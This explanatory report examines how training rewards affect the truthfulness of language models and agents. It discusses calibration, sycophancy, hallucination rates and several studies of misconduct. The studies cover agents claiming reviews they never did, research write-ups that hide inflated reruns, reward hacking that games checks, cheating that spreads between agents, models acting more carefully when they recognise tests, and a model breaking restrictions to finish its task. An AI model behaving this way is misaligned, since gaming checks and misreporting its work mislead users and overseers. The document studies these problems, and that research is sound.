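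A model can learn from forecasts despite the noise in individual outcomes, given enough questions, small enough updates, and an algorithm that preserves the size of the losses. Pretraining is noisy too, since a model that predicts text well still gets a large penalty whenever the next word is unusual or misspelled, but it averages over an enormous number of words. In one of the OpenForecaster experiments, Llama 3.1 (8B) kept improving as the number of questions grew, up to the full set. However, events are much scarcer than words, and many depend on one another, so a thousand questions about one election are closer to a single test than to a thousand.

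Lack of information seems to limit this training first. Mantic's model gained 7 points and then stopped improving, although training continued. Without research, it gained less than half as much. Mantic plans to train its model to search for information too. *Do Your Own Research* shows that this works, but its forecaster has so far only matched a 2025 frontier model. There is also little evidence from live use. The survey notes that OpenForecaster has not been tested with real money or in tournaments against experts.

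In live use, a widely trusted forecast can change the event it predicts. If a well-known model gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training on live events could therefore reward a model for forecasts that came true because people believed them, which can't happen when the events are already over.

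## Tests of agents that act and then report on their work

An agent that finishes a job usually also reports what it did. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a calendar that shows meetings at the wrong hour. If it believes the calendar stores times in Paris time when it actually uses UTC, its fix will fail the tests and receive no reward. Now suppose it gets this right and the tests pass, but its summary claims that it checked all twelve files that use the function it fixed, when it opened only three. The tests cover only the code, so the false claim doesn't lower the reward. Training may even reinforce the claim, because common algorithms make every token of a successful attempt more likely, including those in the summary.

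NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked twelve frontier agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared their final reports with the transcripts. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs (slightly more than half of all runs) it didn't tell the user. When an agent overstated its review, it missed planted defects at nearly twice the rate seen in complete reviews. The agents probably missed these defects because they skipped files, but the false report removes the user's reason to check again.

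### The case for learning from consequences

Five months before Sutton's interview with Patel, he and David Silver, another reinforcement learning researcher, proposed an alternative to imitation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards, which measure what the action did. For a cake recipe, such a reward has to come from someone who has eaten the cake, not from an expert who has only read the recipe. The simulated shop showed the same difference between ratings customers gave before and after they learned what they had bought.

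Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human thought can inherit mistakes that everybody shares. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton write that without such tests, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

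However, an outcome tests a belief only as far as the action depends on it. For example, the errors in Newtonian mechanics make no difference to whether a bridge stands. A false statement can also produce a good outcome. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a health assistant for changes in a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. If the assistant tells the user that evening walks cleanse the liver, and the user walks more, the reward rises and training reinforces the false claim.

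Some of the grounded signals that Silver and Sutton list, such as profit, sales and likes, offer even less protection because a persuasive falsehood can raise them directly. They propose using feedback from users to adjust the reward over time and correct such problems, but add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". This correction depends on users noticing the problem, so it has some of the same weakness as human approval.

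### Learning from the results of an agent's own actions

Many environments supply no usable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether each entry was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, therefore trained agents on the unscored results of their actions.

Zhang and colleagues started with expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, carried them out and recorded the results. The researchers used these records in two ways.

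- **Predicting results.** The model learned to predict the text that followed each action, such as the error message after an invalid date in a flight booking. It then learned to imitate the expert.
- **Explaining results.** The model compared the result of the expert's action with the result of its own and wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

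Training a model to predict the results of its actions partly answers Sutton's objection that a language model predicts only its own next action, because the tokens it predicts are the environment's response. The penalty is the usual log loss, which is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong page after a click. Search training, by contrast, leaves the text returned by the search out of the training calculation.

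Zhang and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights in eight environments. The table gives success rates for the largest, Llama 3.1 (8B), in five of the environments.

| Environment | Imitation only | With predicting results | With explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
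| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. The gains also extended to less familiar versions of some environments. On ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks, predicting results raised the same model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. When Zhang and colleagues then added ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, the models that had learned from their own actions still did better than those that had started with imitation alone.

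The comparison most relevant to false beliefs is with a version in which the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what any alternative would have led to. Training on those explanations lowered success on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%, and on ALFWorld from 80.5% to 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the explanations contained invented facts. The versions also differed in whether the explanations discussed other actions, so seeing the results may not account for the whole gap.

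All these figures measure success at the task. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the agents how confident they were or check whether the explanations were true. A model could correctly buy the blue shirt but give a wrong reason for choosing it.

In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that three of the latest frontier models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This result also concerns how well the models play, and doesn't show how accurately they would describe their own play.

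### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared agents' expected and actual success on 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The average task required changes to 107 lines across about four files, and agents had up to 15 minutes per attempt. A separate instance of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

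| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

After finishing the work, all three models estimated that they had succeeded at least twice as often as they really had, and their estimates hardly distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Confidence did fall during the work, and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was below its true success rate. But confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so the drop gave little warning of which attempts were going wrong.

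For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it, although they were based on less information. With 100 tasks, the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished solution looks plausible and draws attention away from how hard the task was. In one case, a solution that failed had added a field to the list of data that a program fetched. The reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. A second reviewer, told to look for bugs, noticed that later code would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

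Across the 100 tasks, the instruction to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it only became less confident overall. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates lowered ECE to 0.01 without extra review. Claude's estimates fell twice as much for bad solutions as for good ones, which would be more useful, but that difference could be due to chance.

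A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These reviewers couldn't run the tests, so the experiment measures confidence from reading code. An agent that can run its solution is more likely to find out that the solution is wrong, and running code did lower a small model's confidence in its wrong answers to mathematics problems. The experiment's models also date from late 2025, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a related weakness in newer models. On tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work, the newer models preferred their own output to better work by people.

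Training could use the same tests to correct this overconfidence. The test result that determines whether the code earns a reward can also show whether an estimate of 73% was too high. A reward like RLCR would then depend partly on the estimate's accuracy.

### What research agents wrote about their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to do research and write it up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method for language models. Neither had seen a recent human-written paper on SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI compared the agents' results with that paper's improvement over a strong baseline.

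Sol achieved 15% of that improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, write that Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous assessment. But Sol's method slowed training down, and part of its score came from practices outside the task. They describe Fable 5's method as no improvement.

Both agents' reported results looked better than this. When their methods didn't work, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look good. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points too good on average. Both agents acknowledged in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate the scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

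The agents had correctly identified the problem while working but left it out of their write-ups, whereas the overconfident estimates in the software tasks were themselves wrong. Owen and Bye don't settle whether the omission was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. They note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The write-ups described the methods in detail but omitted that the methods did little, or that much of the idea was old. The effect resembles that of the paltering in the simulated shop.

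The test covered a single research problem, so it can't show how common such write-ups are. A larger review suggests they aren't rare. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), researchers assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114 (84%). Only three of the nine agents tested produced any paper that passed the review.

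### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also earn reward from its environment without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. The evaluation group METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its agent software. The measurement of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, so the cheating made it harder for outsiders to learn what the model could do.

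Reward hacking can happen even in a simple environment. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as the number of words in a reply. The program checks only the constraint. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation rated 9.33 out of 10 for quality when there was no constraint. When the reply also had to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but was rated 2 for quality.

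Yoon and colleagues then trained small open models in five configurations, with this kind of check as the reward, and compared the results with those of their own method, CALIF. These are the averages.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality of the answer (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward from the check alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

With the check alone, replies that went from failing to passing lost about two points of quality on average, and replies that had already passed lost 1.26 points. The smallest model's replies shrank from 485 tokens to 152. The released Olmo 3 models show a similar pattern. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with reinforcement learning met more constraints and gave worse answers than the version before it, though the reinforcement learning also included other tasks.

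CALIF adds a bonus for replies that still look like an answer to the request. It uses the original model to calculate how probable the reply would be without the constraint. The reply gets the bonus if it passes the check and is at least as probable as the original model's own constrained reply. If it is more probable than the original model's unconstrained reply, it gets no reward at all. This upper limit matters because a plain bonus for probability led to another form of reward hacking, in which the replies were long, repetitive and easy to predict, and had a quality rating of 1.91.

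Neither the problem nor the remedy is specifically about truth. In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality on five criteria, one of which was accuracy. CALIF's bonus depends on what the original model was likely to write, so a familiar claim can receive it whether the claim is true or false.

### How cheating spread among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass that test only by breaking a rule in its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

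When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of teammates' earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. In that setting, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so the teammate alone doesn't explain the rise from 7% to 94%. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. In a cleaner comparison that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for an older model, GPT-4.1.

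An agent that sees an accepted cheat could learn that cheating is allowed, or it could learn how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the agents responded to whether cheating appeared to be allowed. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated, so agents can learn a method even from a rejected cheat.

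The agents' weights never changed in these experiments, so the agents learned from information rather than reward. Vaid also gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect ended with the conversation. The effect could last longer if a developer trained later models on work that the faulty check had accepted.

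Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

### The task's facts or the checker's habits

A model that reliably passes a flawed check may have correctly learned what the checker accepts. As long as doing the task is the only way to pass, the model earns the same reward for knowing this as for knowing the task. Researchers can separate the two by changing the checker and testing whether the model still does the task.

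Yoon and colleagues evaluated models on ComplexBench, which uses detailed criteria instead of a simple checking program. After the models were trained with the checking program alone, their scores for format, the criterion most like what the program checks, rose in four of the five configurations, but their scores for the other three criteria fell in all five. The models had mostly learned what the program measured. Zhang and colleagues' agents kept much of their advantage when the environment changed, which suggests that they had learned more about how the environment works.

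Another way is to keep the task fixed and change only what the model can infer about the checker. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Since the task was otherwise the same, Fable 5.2 must have been responding to the added line. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they concern only one task.

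*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments. But some of Fable 5.2's reports gave different numbers from its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. These reports made the attempts look honest at first glance.

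A developer could penalize such reports by checking them too. The transcript records which files an agent opened and how often it repeated a run, and the code contains the numbers it used, so a program could compare these with the report and lower the reward for a mismatch. The program couldn't easily check a claim that a method is new, because that takes someone who knows the field. The agent could also avoid the penalty by writing vaguer reports, unless it had to state what it had left undone to earn the reward.

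## Observation of released models

Companies rarely train a released chatbot on only one kind of feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rewards for ChatGPT depend partly on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and on whether users like them. If the finished model is overconfident or flatters people, the cause could be any of these rewards or the text it learned from. Observation can show how often released models are wrong, but it seldom isolates the cause. The most informative cases are those in which a developer has described the same model before and after a change.

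### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training (all training after pretraining) on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer. Post-training raised the expected calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074.

A pretrained model should be calibrated on this measure because log loss, its training penalty, is a proper scoring rule for the next token, and on a multiple-choice question the next token is the answer. RLHF rewards a whole response for being preferred, so it doesn't keep the probability of a letter in line with the chance that the letter is right. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the loss of calibration, since GPT-4's average score on a range of exams was almost the same before and after post-training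 (73.7% and 74.0%). But post-training included supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The loss of calibration was also modest compared with that of the smallest model Yaldiz and colleagues trained with right-or-wrong rewards, which had an ECE of 0.24 on the same kind of confidence.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that post-trained models could still give useful information about their own reliability. They asked models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to write a probability next to each answer, then compared it with the probability the model assigned to that answer, which they estimated by repeated sampling where the company didn't reveal it. On questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, the written probability was usually better calibrated, often with about half the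 expected calibration error. Calibration improved further when the model listed several possible answers first. RLHF may therefore distort a model's token probabilities without removing its ability to report its own accuracy.

Models' stated confidence has been unreliable on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. Kalai and colleagues note that in mid-2025 every model on its leaderboard got less than 30% right, and most had a calibration error above 70%. Those models must have stated high confidence on most of the questions they got wrong. However, the exam's organizers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

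### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory (what it retains about a user between conversations) and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not specify what that signal measured.

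Some invented numbers show how a second reward can do this without replacing the first. Suppose the primary signal gives 1 to a response that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that agrees with the user's mistake, while user feedback gives 0.5 to the correction and 0.9 to the agreement. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction scores 0.90 and the agreement 0.50. If it has 30%, the correction scores 0.65 and the agreement 0.75. The agreement scores higher whenever the primary signal has less than 40% of the weight, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

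OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

- **Offline tests.** These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had some tests of hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to follow progress, not to block a release.
- **Trials with users.** A small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
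- **Hands-on testing by staff.** Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The user trial was unlikely to detect the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a trial whether it has become more useful or only more agreeable. The immediate ratings in the simulated shop had the same weakness.

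OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers despite the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which resembles the hindsight ratings in the shop experiment.

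This is the strongest field evidence that rewarding user approval can make a model less truthful. Williams and Carroll had shown the effect with simulated users, but ChatGPT had about 500 million real users a week. OpenAI also knew what it had changed in training, which outsiders almost never know, and had no obvious interest in blaming its own reward. The behavior appeared with the update, and OpenAI restored the earlier, more balanced version to remove it.

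But the rollback removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. The thumbs reward may have done harm only in combination with the other changes, or it may have done harm alone and the tests missed it. Retraining the model without the thumbs reward and changing nothing else would decide between these possibilities, but OpenAI's account includes no such run. It also gives no figure for how much more often the model agreed with false statements. Much of the behavior it describes, such as encouraging someone's anger, concerns judgment and tone as much as fact.

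### More right answers and more wrong ones

Tests with an answer key measure factual error more directly. OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. Their system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, gave results for both models and the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA: right, wrong | SimpleQA: right, wrong |
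|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47%, 16% | 47%, 44% |
| o3 | 59%, 33% | 49%, 51% |
| o4-mini | 36%, 48% | 20%, 79% |

Newspapers reported the 48% figure, and OECD's *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025) includes a South Korean headline that contrasts it with the models' supposed improvement.

On PersonQA, o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than the older o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true ones and more false ones. A user who gives one point for a right answer and deducts less than about 0.7 for a wrong one should prefer o3, and a user who deducts more should prefer o1. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than o1, so it scores lower at any penalty. OpenAI attributed this partly to its size, because smaller models know less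 about the world.

The change from o1 to o3 resembles what Wei and colleagues produced by scoring "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Comparing the two models doesn't establish that more reinforcement learning on checkable answers made o3 guess, because OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning too. OpenAI called for more research into the cause.

A few months later OpenAI released a small model, GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning version answered 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and gave no answer to 52%, while o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and gave no answer to 1%. GPT-5-mini scores slightly lower than o4-mini if only right answers count, but higher with even a small penalty for errors.

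To check whether GPT-5-mini was only less willing to answer in general, Kalai and colleagues also ran their comparison after telling both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then almost never abstained. Its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave under the default instructions. It had therefore been fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. The comparison doesn't show which part of its training produced this ability.

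### Four frontier models under stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a larger test, asking Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used each model's default settings and caution that this was not a controlled comparison between companies. They first asked the questions without saying how they would score the answers. The first three columns of figures below are derived from the published scores and are accurate to within about a point.

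| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong after a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

Claude got the fewest questions right, but it abstained on a third of the questions. If each wrong answer loses one point, Claude scores slightly higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4, although their shares of right answers were both 12 percentage points higher. When instructed to guess, Claude raised its share of right answers to 46%, so roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld were right.

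Next, Kalai and colleagues stated a scoring rule in each question, equivalent to losing 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Abstaining on every question scores 0 under all three rules. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored above 0, from 0.14 for Claude to 0.46 for Gemini. Stating this penalty in the question raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0, so each would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a well-calibrated model's answers would be right more than 75% of the time on average. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, and fewer than 90% were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still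 answered too often.

The last column of the table shows the results when each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell by about two thirds for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only by a third for Claude. This is probably because Claude was already abstaining on many questions where its answers varied, so more of its remaining mistakes were ones it repeated, which answering twice doesn't catch.

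The check also removed correct answers. When no penalty was stated, it lowered accuracy by 3 points (Claude) to 13 points (Grok), so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason not to use it. When a penalty was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

These results show that frontier models from 2025 remained overconfident about obscure facts. SimpleQA's creators chose the questions because an earlier model had answered them incorrectly, so the results can't show how the same models behave on the questions people usually ask.

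### Error rates in ordinary conversations

In a separate test, OpenAI used another AI model with web access to look for mistakes in responses to thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The trade site Aigazine reports the figures from the GPT-5.2 system card.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
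| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of the SimpleQA questions, yet only 7.3% of the responses from its reasoning version had a major error here. Different settings and definitions explain part of the gap, but the questions probably explain most of it, so an error rate is hard to interpret without a description of what the model had to answer.

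Progress also wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5. Aigazine reports an improvement of "roughly 30 to 40 percent" for GPT-5.2, which is close to the drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in the share of responses with a major error. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, that share fell by about a fifth.

Newer figures suggest a much larger improvement. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released on October 26, 2026, cut the factual error rate from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. Blake doesn't name the test or the model that scored 53.6%. The baseline is probably GPT-5.6 Terra, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the new model as its successor and as "a significant step up on factuality".

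The test probably used conversations that users had flagged, not ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, follows its hallucinations heading with one titled "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same arrangement and no other test under hallucinations. If the 53.6% comes from this test, it is an error rate on conversations that users had already marked as faulty, which would explain why it is so high.

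Such a test can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated. If a developer collects the prompts that the older model got wrong and runs both models on them again, the older one might be wrong on half of them and the newer one on only 10%, although neither is more accurate overall. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller, and it disappears if users flagged the answers of some third model. But a fall from 53.6% to 16.7% on flagged cases wouldn't mean that Terra makes a third as many errors in ordinary use.

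Blake treats 16.7% as the minimum that companies using the model should expect. If the cases were flagged ones, it is more likely the maximum, because everyday prompts should cause fewer errors than prompts that have already caused one.

The prompts in a test built from flagged cases come from people with actual questions, and a report of a factual mistake is more specific than a thumbs-down on an answer someone dislikes. But like RLHF, such a test can catch only mistakes that somebody noticed.

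For systems newer than GPT-5, the evidence on search is weaker than OpenAI's test on biographies. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which web retrieval combined with extended reasoning brought the hallucination rate to 8.6%. The study reports only their combined effect, so search's contribution is unknown. In the same study, a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' finding that models behave more cautiously when instructed to.

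### Honesty tests and models that recognize them

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests for errors about facts separately from errors about the input a model receives. It also tests whether the model accepts a false premise or gives in under pressure. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly all of these measures. Honesty was a core aim of its training, so the training may well have helped, but Mythos Preview also differs from its predecessors in other ways.

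Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also used a net score that Kalai and colleagues describe, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. This score can't be compared with an error rate on cases that ChatGPT users flagged, so the companies' figures don't show whose models are more truthful.

A model can also do well on factual questions and still mislead people about its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's main findings, including that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. On most other alignment tests, they performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra. As with the research agents' write-ups, a lower rate of factual error wouldn't show whether a model makes such omissions.

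Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* that GPT-6.1 Terra broke restrictions to complete its task in nearly 30% of simulated runs, although OpenAI advertised it as more factual.

Developers' figures can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had configured the test incorrectly. A harder problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Wheatley mentions evidence of this in Terra, and Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 was more careful about cheating when it recognized a test. If models are also more careful about facts when they recognize a test, published error rates will be too low. Prompts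 from real conversations should be harder to recognize as tests, which is another reason to use the cases that users flag.
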